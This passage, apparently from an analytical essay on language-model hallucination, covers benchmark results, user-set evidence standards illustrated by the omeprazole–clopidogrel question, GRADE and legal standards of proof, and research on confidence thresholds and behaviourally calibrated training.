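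LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna date from early 2023. Many experiments in the previous sections used models from 2023 or 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. A method could help less on a newer model because its developer has already removed the errors the method corrects. It could also help more, since a larger model may hold more knowledge that a better decoding rule or further training could bring out. Published tests on the leading models would settle this, but outside researchers rarely have the access to run them.

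Benchmarks of finished products at least show how much hallucination remains. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge across many fields. It calculates the hallucination rate by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate shows how often the model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the highest accuracy, 39% each, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

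The figures are easier to compare when converted into the terms of the first section. I count partly correct answers with abstentions here, so the last two columns are approximate.

| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. TruthRL's reward uses the same weighting. A model that declined every question would score zero. Most of the leading models tested at launch scored below that, and only three scored above it. However, the questions are hard, and a user for whom a right answer helps more than a wrong one hurts would judge these models less harshly.

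Knowing more and guessing less are separate abilities. *AA-Omniscience* places Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, among the models with lower accuracy but a low hallucination rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Llama team had added refusals to its fine-tuning data. Such training should lower the hallucination rate, but there is no version of the model trained without those refusals to compare it with.

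*HalluHard* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, with 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is faulty, for instance because the cited work does not exist, or if the source does not support the claim. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

The 81% and the 60% do not show which model is more reliable, because the two benchmarks define hallucination very differently. The first counts a wrong answer without a citation, while the second also penalises a true claim with a bad source. The figures, from November 2025 and February 2026, are also old for this field, as developers have since released much stronger models. They suggest that hallucination was still common on difficult questions at that time, after several years of work on remedies.

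#### What developers disclose

Neither benchmark can show which methods helped, because a finished product combines many of them. The developers know more and have published some of what they know. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI used synthetic examples of hallucination to train GPT-4's reward model, and that reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30% to 60%. This suggests that fine-tuning can reduce imitation of popular falsehoods in a large commercial model. But the comparison covers the whole reinforcement learning stage, which also had other aims, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hallucination data.

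The makers of Llama 2 reported a different approach, giving extra weight to factual sources such as Wikipedia during pretraining. Lamba and colleagues list Llama 2's truthfulness score as rising from 50.18 to 64.14 through fine-tuning, and its share of toxic output as falling from 24.6% to 0.01%. Both changes come from the full process of turning the base model into a chatbot, most of which did not involve marking factual errors.

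Outsiders have a harder time telling which decoding method a provider uses. *Beyond Tokens* notes that Google used greedy decoding in its report on Gemini and that many commercial interfaces offer it. A provider could also run a contrastive method on its own servers, and users would see only the finished text. Measuring the method's effect would require results from the same model with and without it. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning for factuality would require two copies of a model that differ only in that training.

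## What an evidence standard is, and whether these methods let the user set it

Before a provider could publish hallucination rates for two copies of a model that differ only in their training for factuality, someone would have to decide which sources to check the answers against and how to score claims that those sources don't mention. In the experiments described so far, researchers made both decisions. Min and colleagues picked Wikipedia, for instance, and Wu and colleagues had workers check answers against a few supplied passages. People who use a model may have good reasons to decide differently.

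An evidence standard is a rule for when a model may state a claim as fact. It specifies which sources count, how much support a claim needs from them, and what the model should do when that support is lacking. For a claim $c$,

$$\text{output}(c) = \begin{cases} \text{state } c & \text{if } \text{support}_S(c) \ge k \\ f(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the set of sources that count, $k$ is the required support, and $f$ is the fallback, such as leaving the claim out or labelling it as untested. The required support can be a probability or a condition such as "two independent reports". The formula omits a fourth part, which is who chooses $S$, $k$ and $f$. That could be the developer, a company that deploys the model, a professional body or the user.

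A standard differs from confidence, a number that the model computes or reports for a claim. A model could be 95% confident that two drugs interact because its training data repeated the same warning hundreds of times. A user who accepts only clinical trials as evidence would still need a trial that supports the claim. A confidence threshold is one way to set $k$, but it doesn't set $S$.

Faithfulness and citations don't guarantee that an answer meets the user's standard of evidence either. A summary can be faithful to an anonymous blog post whether or not the post belongs in $S$. A citation shows the reader where to look, but the user might reject the source, and Huang notes that a relevant citation may support only part of a statement.

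Hedging a claim reduces the support it needs but doesn't tell the reader what support exists. "Drug A may weaken drug B" could fairly describe a test-tube result, a few case reports, or large studies that disagree. A model can hedge claims that fall short of the user's standard, but that is a poor option if the user asked it to leave such claims out.

### One question about two drugs

Clopidogrel keeps blood platelets from clumping, and doctors prescribe it to people with a new stent in a coronary artery. It also raises the risk of stomach bleeding, so many of these patients take a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), a drug such as omeprazole that reduces stomach acid. Does omeprazole make clopidogrel less effective at preventing heart attacks?

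The evidence conflicts on whether taking omeprazole, a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), with clopidogrel harms patients. The body uses an enzyme called CYP2C19 to help turn clopidogrel into its active form, and omeprazole binds to the same enzyme. *Mechanisms of CYP450 Inhibition* describes a clinical study in which taking both drugs lowered the level of the active form in the blood. *Adverse cardiovascular outcomes associated with proton pump inhibitor use* (Padhi, Khatib and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 studies of patient outcomes after a stent or similar procedure. In observational studies, where researchers record outcomes without assigning treatments, patients on a PPI had heart attacks at a 19% higher rate (95% confidence interval 7% to 30%). In randomised trials, the risk of cardiovascular events was practically the same with and without a PPI (ratio 1.02, interval 0.88 to 1.18).

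An earlier review of 156,823 patients, *PPIs Are Not Responsible for Elevating Cardiovascular Risk in Patients on Clopidogrel*, found the same split. Major cardiac events were 22% more common with a PPI across all studies, but about equally common with and without one in randomised trials (ratio 0.99).

One likely reason is that patients on PPIs were older and sicker to begin with, as *Impact of Proton Pump Inhibitor Therapy on the Efficacy of Clopidogrel* points out. That paper's analysis of two large trials gave mixed results. In CREDO, PPI users did worse whether they took clopidogrel or a placebo, which suggests the combination was not the cause. In CAPRIE, PPI users did worse on clopidogrel but not on aspirin.

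Now suppose that a clinician, a journalist and a researcher each put the question to a model.

| | Clinician | Journalist | Researcher collecting hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources that count | Randomised trials | Published studies and qualified experts | Anything, including laboratory work |
| Support needed | A trial that counted heart attacks or similar events | Two independent sources | A plausible mechanism or a single observation |
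| If support is lacking | Say that no trial answers the question | Leave the claim out | Keep the claim, labelled as untested |
| A claim that passes | Trials have not found more heart problems with a PPI | In two separate studies, patients taking both drugs had more heart problems | Omeprazole may weaken clopidogrel by occupying its enzyme |

The three claims are compatible, and each is a reasonable reading of the evidence. An evaluator whose reference answer was "no interaction" might still mark two of them as hallucinations.

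Even these simple standards, such as the clinician's, need more detail before a model could apply them. *Antiplatelet and Antithrombin Strategies in Acute Coronary Syndrome* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients on clopidogrel to omeprazole or a placebo. Cardiovascular events occurred in 4.9% of the omeprazole group and 5.7% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 0.99, but its confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.44, so the trial could not rule out a 44% increase. The trial also used a special pill with a delayed-release core of omeprazole, so the result may not apply to two ordinary tablets taken together.

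"Randomised" is ambiguous too. Padhi and colleagues list an Italian study of 1,970 patients as a randomised trial, but it compares PPI users with non-users, adjusting for age, sex and clinical presentation. The adjustment suggests that patients were not randomly assigned to take PPIs. If so, the study's evidence about PPIs is observational, even though its patients were in a trial of something else. A model that searched only for the word "randomised" would accept it.

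The journalist could rely on two studies from the same review. One followed 99,836 patients in Sweden and found 23% more heart attacks among PPI users, and the other followed 4,635 patients in the United States and found 27% more major cardiac events. But the review also lists a Chinese study of 7,868 patients and an American one of 2,651 that found no significant difference. Both "studies found more heart problems" and "studies found no clear difference" therefore satisfy the two-source rule, so the journalist also needs a rule for conflicting findings. The journalist would also have to check that sources are independent, because the two reviews probably share many of the same studies, and Huang warns that several retrieved passages may derive from one article. Even independent sources can share a bias, such as sicker patients being more likely to take PPIs.

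The researcher has the loosest standard but still needs accurate labels. The enzyme hypothesis implies that PPIs that hardly affect CYP2C19 should be safer. In one analysis that *Impact of Proton Pump Inhibitor Therapy* cites, the risk was higher with all PPIs, regardless of how the body broke them down. A useful list of hypotheses would include that result as evidence against the enzyme hypothesis.

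### Standards in medicine and law

Medicine has a widely used system for rating evidence, called GRADE. Over 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain how reviewers apply it. They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

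- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies;
- unexplained disagreement between results;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question;
- imprecision;
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished.

They can raise the rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.

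The omeprazole trial shows how this differs from the clinician's simple rule. As a very rough guide, an interval that reaches below 0.75 or above 1.25 may justify a lower rating for imprecision. This trial's interval does both. The trial's use of a special pill is a reason to lower the rating again, for indirectness. A reviewer could therefore rate its evidence about ordinary tablets as low, the level at which observational studies start.

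GRADE also allows observational evidence that the clinician would exclude. Randomised trials may not report rare harms such as suicide attempts, and Schünemann and colleagues encourage reviewers to look for those harms in other kinds of study. A model restricted to trials could truthfully answer that no trial had found a rare side effect, and the clinician might take this as reassurance.

Under the current GRADE guidance, quoted in HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE*, high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, while low or very low certainty leads to a weaker, conditional one. Applying GRADE takes judgment at every step, so the handbook says that two people should ideally rate the evidence independently and that they must record their reasons.

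In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards of proof that courts use. An ordinary dispute over money requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Some courts require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for accusations of fraud. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The burden of proof supplies the fallback by determining which side loses if the evidence falls short.

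The Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. Under a preponderance standard, they share it roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of it because convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. In this case, Texas wanted to confine a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court required clear and convincing evidence because a mistaken confinement would harm him far more than a mistaken release would harm the state.

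### The cost of being wrong

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that science works the same way. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as common significance levels, with the caveat that there is nothing sacred about them.

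Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, supplied a way to calculate the required confidence in the course of criticising Rudner. Suppose that acting on a hypothesis brings a gain $G$ if it is true and a loss $L$ if it is false, and that not acting brings neither. If the hypothesis has probability $p$, acting is worthwhile on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

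Jeffrey's example is whether the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, trying is justified when the probability that the ice will hold is above 0.5. If a soaking is nine times as bad, that probability has to exceed 0.9.

This reasoning can also justify a very low standard. *Updates on the Clinical Evidenced Herb-Warfarin Interactions* reports that in 2004 the British medicines regulator advised patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, to avoid cranberry juice. The regulator relied on case reports, including one of a patient who died, although the review also cites clinical research that found no significant effect. Patients lose little by giving up cranberry juice, whereas missing a real interaction could kill them.

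One objection to Rudner is that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of $p$ means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey considered this reply one of the most serious difficulties for the view that scientists should only report probabilities, but did not think it was enough to defend Rudner's position.

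Jeffrey's main objection is that the same hypothesis can serve many purposes. For example, a physician who wants to vaccinate children against polio needs to be surer that a batch of vaccine contains no active virus than a veterinarian who wants to vaccinate monkeys, so no single decision to accept or reject that hypothesis would suit both. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give both of them the probability that the hypothesis is true or make a separate decision for each use.

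A language model is in the position of Jeffrey's scientist, because the same weights serve the physician and the veterinarian. A fixed threshold for asserting claims would be too low for one or too high for the other. Giving everyone a probability would help if users differed only in how harmful an error would be, but the clinician and the researcher also disagree about which evidence should count. The clinician needs $P(c \mid \text{trials})$, while the researcher needs $P(c \mid \text{all evidence})$. In principle, it would be better for the clinician to consider all the evidence and discount the weaker studies, as GRADE does, but that requires trusting the model to discount them well.

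### The case for a common minimum

Even if the right standard of evidence depends on the use, the user may not be the right person to choose it, because a mistake often harms someone else. A clinician's error can harm patients, and a journalist's can mislead readers. In court, litigants don't choose the standard of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court described it as the degree of confidence that "our society thinks" a judge or jury should have. *Inductive Risk* quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas making a similar point about science, that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error "and set burdens of proof accordingly".

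There are also practical reasons to set a minimum. Most people will never write down an evidence standard, so a developer has to provide a default. Someone who wants support for a rumour could set the standard low enough for any rumour to pass. People also copy answers and send them on, so a list of untested hypotheses may reach a patient without the labels that mark them as untested.

These reasons don't justify applying the strictest standard to everyone. Jeffrey rejected that solution because it would give the wrong result for every less demanding use. The Court likewise declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt before confining someone in a hospital, because psychiatrists can seldom be that certain and many people in desperate need of treatment might have gone without it. A model that stated only what randomised trials had established would be of little use to the researcher.

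A sensible minimum would instead rule out conduct that hardly any honest user needs, such as inventing a source or presenting a hypothesis as an established finding. Where the standard is a confidence threshold, the developer could set a lower limit and let users raise it, so that $t = \max(t_{\min}, t_{\text{user}})$. The ruling on Texas similarly made every state require clear and convincing evidence but let states add the word "unequivocal", as the Texas trial judge had done. Users would still need a way to set a stricter standard.

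### Do decoding and fine-tuning leave the standard open?

The claim that these methods leave the user's standard open rests on three premises:

1. A decoding rule fixes a reference prediction and a strength, and does not represent sources.
2. A fine-tuned model learns the standard of the annotators or the reference corpus used to judge its training answers.
3. A benchmark scores answers against one reference, so a better score does not show that a model can follow a different standard.

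If all three premises are true, decoding and fine-tuning methods, as researchers usually build and test them, don't address the user's standard. Each premise is largely right but needs qualifying.

#### Decoding rules and sources

The score that Huang uses to compare contrastive methods contains two predictions, two weights and a set of allowed tokens. None of these represents a source or an amount of support. This is entirely true of DoLa, which compares layers of one model. Context-aware decoding (CAD) is different because it works on a document, and a user who supplies the document has chosen a source.

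A provider could also let users adjust $\alpha$, the strength of the contrast. In the earlier example about the capital of Washington, CAD switches from Olympia to the passage's wrong answer, Spokane, once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.06. This setting controls how far the model defers to the document, but it doesn't let users set how much evidence a claim needs.

The limitation is clearer with several documents. Suppose the prompt contains an observational study that found more heart attacks with PPIs and a randomised trial that did not. CAD's reference prediction omits both documents, so a larger $\alpha$ amplifies their combined effect. This favours the trial only if the model already gave it more weight than the observational study. CAD can therefore serve a user who trusts one particular document, but it can't rank documents by itself.

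#### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning uses sources, but the developers choose them before any user asks a question. A model trained on judgments based on those sources becomes more likely to write what the judges would have accepted, and it also learns to repeat their mistakes. When Wu and colleagues inspected 20 sentences that their factuality reward model had misjudged, they found that many paraphrased the source passage instead of copying it, so some of the training signal depended on wording.

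Their experiment on adjusting the rewards is the best evidence against the second premise. They trained the model three times, changing only the weight of the relevance reward. The first three scores in the table come from the reward models themselves.

| Weight for relevance | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
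| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

The share of sentences without factual errors rose by ten percentage points, although the weight of the reward for factual accuracy did not change. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward discourages the model from including background information from the passages. When that reward had less weight, the model used more of this information, and its answers became longer and more accurate. The researchers found this pattern in 24 of the 30 examples they inspected by hand.

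They argue that adjusting the weights gives end users more control over training, which could be valuable in educational software, for instance. The experiment does show that developers can get clearly different behaviour from the same human feedback. But each row of the table is a separately trained model, so a person who can't train one could at best choose among models that developers had already trained. All three versions also treat a claim as an error if the supplied passages don't support it. Changing the weights would not make the model require two supporting passages instead of one, or reject a passage because it reports an observational study.

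The second premise, however, does not account for the passages, which both the language model and the factuality reward model received as input in this experiment. A user could replace them with reports of randomised trials and so change the evidence without retraining. If the model had learned to stay within whatever passages it receives, the user would control $S$ and the developers would still control $k$ and $f$.

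#### What a benchmark score can show

The third premise holds for FActScore and the other benchmarks behind most of the results in earlier sections. These benchmarks never vary their instructions about evidence, so a model that ignored all such instructions could score as high as one that followed them all. A higher score under one standard can also mean a worse result under another. For example, CAD's large gain on NQ-Swap would have been a loss on a test that checked answers against real-world facts.

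FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts and false premises, comes closer to testing two standards. Its strict mode checks every assertion in an answer, while its relaxed mode accepts a correct main answer as long as the other details don't contradict it. But the evaluator applies both modes to finished answers, without asking the model to satisfy either one.

Huang calls the choice of authority under conflict an open research question and proposes a better test. A model would answer the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false one, with insufficient evidence, and with an instruction to treat a counterfactual document as true. Annotators would mark which source should prevail in each case. Some recent benchmarks vary the instructions about sources, and their results are better evidence on this premise than another record score on FActScore would be.

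#### Writing the standard into the prompt

A user can tell the model to use only randomised trials and to say so if there are none. This is a serious reply to the argument, because neither decoding nor fine-tuning removes the option. Developers already train models to follow instructions, and a capable model may follow this one well.

Whether a model can apply a user's evidence standard depends partly on where the evidence comes from. Pretraining doesn't attach a list of sources to each fact a model learns. A model that answers from memory may write "randomised trials show" because the phrase is likely in that context, and that claim may itself be a hallucination. The model can apply the standard better when the prompt contains the trial reports, because it can use their descriptions of how the researchers assigned treatments.

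A decoding method might also change how closely the model follows such instructions, as contrasting LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B apparently did. If a model with DoLa or factuality training follows the clinician's rule, its ordinary instruction tuning may be the reason. To find out, researchers would have to give the model the same instructions with and without the method.

Courts are similarly uncertain about the effect of instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that it knew of no direct studies of how jurors understand the three standards of proof, and that the standards' effect on decisions might be unknowable. The effect of instructions is easier to study in models, because researchers can ask the same question under many different instructions and compare the answers.

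### Unaddressed, but not impossible

Most researchers who developed these methods did not build in a user's standard of evidence or test for one, but that doesn't show that decoding or fine-tuning could never accommodate one.

To exclude observational studies, the clinician could leave them out of the prompt, which would be simpler and safer than using them in contrastive decoding. In the contrastive version, the main prediction would come from a prompt with the trials and the reference prediction from a prompt with the observational studies. Decoding would then favour tokens that the trials made more likely. But this would steer the output away from whatever the observational studies report, which will sometimes be true, while the clinician only wants to ignore them.

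Fine-tuning is more promising. Developers could make the reward depend on the stated standard $e$, training with $R(x, y, e)$ instead of the usual $R(x, y)$. The answer "in two separate studies, patients taking both drugs had more heart problems" would then get a high reward under the journalist's standard and a low one under the clinician's. A model trained on many pairs of answers and standards might learn to adapt its answers to the standard, perhaps even to standards absent from its training.

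Someone would have to judge the same answers under each standard, which would be expensive. Wu and colleagues note that even defining suitable feedback for a new task takes considerable manual work, and that feedback from ordinary users is not always clean. The required confidence is the easiest part of the standard to let users set, because it is a single number that developers can state in a prompt and vary during training. Researchers have trained models to follow such a number, and some procedures guarantee an error rate under stated assumptions. Requirements for sources are harder, because a judge has to recognise that a "trial" did not randomise the drug in question, or that two news reports repeat the same press release, before it can reward the right answer.

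## Letting the user set the required confidence

One line in a prompt can specify how confident a model must be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed such a line in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but for benchmarks rather than everyday use. They argue that models hallucinate partly because the usual tests reward guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

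Their explanation begins with pretraining, which they show will produce errors even if the training text contains none. Any language model can double as a classifier of statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

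Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, $|E|$ is the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

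Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the usual scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

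In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without mentioning a scoring rule, then with a note that only right answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
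|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini overtook it in accuracy when instructed that errors carried no penalty. The instruction raised GPT-5 mini's share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5 mini had been right to decline most of those questions, but the usual accuracy score penalised it for doing so.

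### Setting the price of an error

The proposed remedy is to write the scoring rule into each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than declining when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, and adding $pt$ to both sides gives $p > t$. So the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right exceeds the threshold and to decline otherwise.

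A model that is 80% confident should therefore answer at some thresholds and not at others:

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper lists a cost of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3, which is the value in the 2026 version.)

This is Jeffrey's rule for acting on a hypothesis, with a gain of 1 and a loss of $t/(1-t)$.

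Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that follows the rule at every threshold. An evaluator can test for it by varying $t$ and counting right and wrong answers, so the model never has to state a probability. They also point out that one model could be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a less cautious one under others.

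They would prefer penalties that reflect the harm an error does in real use, but consider this impractical for a benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the users, so they accept arbitrary thresholds. A single user could choose a threshold that fits the task, though the 2026 version notes that users rarely state one.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues tested whether four leading models from 2025 would follow a stated rule on SimpleQA. Their prompts mostly described a reward for declining, equivalent to a penalty for errors. The table gives the average score when an error subtracts one point, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$. In the last column, the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

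| | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and they declined more often as the threshold rose. But they did not decline often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

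A negative score means that the selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those given, is above $1-t$. When the prompt required 75% confidence, more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong, and when it required 90%, more than a tenth were. A user could not have relied on these models to meet the required confidence, though newer models may do better.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a fuller prompt. It asks the model to state its confidence, announces payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and declining, and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If the payoffs are $+\alpha$, $-\beta$ and $+\gamma$, answering pays when

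$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The main version gives the model +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, so it should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. On PopQA, where many of the questions concern obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of the questions, with 53.3% of its answers wrong, to answering 56.4%, with 35.5% wrong. A model that applied the rule perfectly would have gotten at most 30% of its answers wrong.

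The prompt was not clearly better than the simpler method of keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence. At the same coverage, that method gave GPT-5 mini an error rate of 32.3%. Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improved the choice of which questions to decline by 28.7% on average. That average combines gains of 78% on Llama 3 8B and 16% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a loss of 8% on GPT-5 mini.

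They also gave GPT-5 mini extreme payoffs. The fourth column below shows the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining, calculated from the formula.

| Right | Wrong | Declining | Confidence needed | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never worth answering | 28.5% |

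Multiplying the penalty for errors by a hundred had practically no effect on GPT-5 mini. Offering 40 points for declining, when a correct answer earned only 1, made the model more cautious, but it still answered roughly 43% of the questions, judging by the other figures reported for this test. The model evidently treated the payoffs as a general hint about caution and did not work out a threshold from them. A user can prompt such a model to be more or less careful, but can't set a particular error rate this way.

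### Training a model to state its confidence

If prompting is too imprecise, developers can train the model on the rule instead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, did this at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

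Their first attempt followed the proposal literally. For each training problem, they drew $t$ at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and used the scores above as the reward. The model learned to refuse, but its refusal rate hardly depended on $t$. At $t = 0$, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, it still refused too often and was often less accurate than a model trained in the usual way. At $t = 1$, it was still overconfident.

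Wu, Liu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The GRPO formula they used in this experiment may also have contributed. When the sampled solutions are all either wrong answers or refusals, the size of the penalty cancels out, as it did for the search agents that learned to refuse for a tiny reward. Training then encourages refusal equally at $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$. These were preliminary runs with one small model, so they don't prove that the direct approach must fail.

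#### Applying the threshold afterwards

In the second approach, the model gives an answer and a confidence $p$, and a separate rule withholds the answer if $p < t$. Because $t$ is not in the prompt, the user can change it without retraining the model or asking the question again.

To find a suitable reward, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and a refusal $2t-1$. Answering still pays exactly when the probability of being right exceeds $t$. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds. With a stated confidence of $p$, the model answers at every threshold up to $p$ and refuses at every threshold above it, so

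$$R = \int_0^p (\pm 1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt$$

The second integral equals $p - p^2$. The first is $p$ for a right answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. The reward is therefore $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, or in one formula

$$R = 2p\,v - p^2$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Under this reward, the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. If it states a confidence of $p$ and its real chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. With a real chance of 80%, the average reward is 0.64 for stating 0.8, 0.60 for stating 1.0, and 0.55 for stating 0.5. The highest possible average is $q^2$, so the model also gains by becoming more accurate. A hedged answer can be the best choice under this reward, which it never was under the rewards that Schulman proposed in 2023.

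A third approach uses the critic, a network that is already part of the PPO training algorithm and predicts how much reward an answer will get. Its prediction at the last token can serve as the confidence.

#### What the gain measures

The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. For every threshold, the researchers calculated the share of problems the model got right and the share it got wrong, with refusals counting as neither. They averaged each share over all thresholds from 0 to 1, took the ratio of right to wrong, and compared it with the ratio at $t = 0$, where the model always answers:

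$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{\text{average right}\,/\,\text{average wrong}}{\text{right at } t=0\,/\,\text{wrong at } t=0}$$

A gain of zero means the stated confidence doesn't help filter out errors. The last column of the table gives the calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| BeyondAIME | Right at $t = 0$ | Gain | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
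| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.084 | 0.632 |
| Usual reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 0.101 | 0.560 |
| Trained to state one confidence | 39.5% | 0.802 | 0.177 |
| Trained to state a confidence for each step, multiplied together | 38.5% | 0.806 | 0.166 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 1.202 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.207 | 0.160 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.515 | 0.164 |

The training raised the gain about eightfold compared with the usual reinforcement learning, without reducing accuracy. At individual thresholds, the version with one stated confidence and the critic came close to the ideal, in which at least a share $t$ of the answers given at threshold $t$ are right.

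In the comparison with GPT-5 highlighted in the paper's abstract, the small model is better at filtering out its own errors, but a user would still get more right answers per wrong one from GPT-5. The gain measures improvement over a model's own starting point, and GPT-5 started far ahead. Assuming natural logarithms, the small model's gain of 0.806 multiplies its ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2, from 0.63 to about 1.4, while GPT-5's gain of 0.207 raises its ratio from 2.1 to about 2.6. GPT-5 also had no special training for this test and was only prompted for its confidence.

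Wu, Liu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. The version with one stated confidence reached a gain of 0.411, up from 0.066 before training but below GPT-5's 0.498. Some ability to recognise doubtful answers therefore carried over from mathematics to factual questions.

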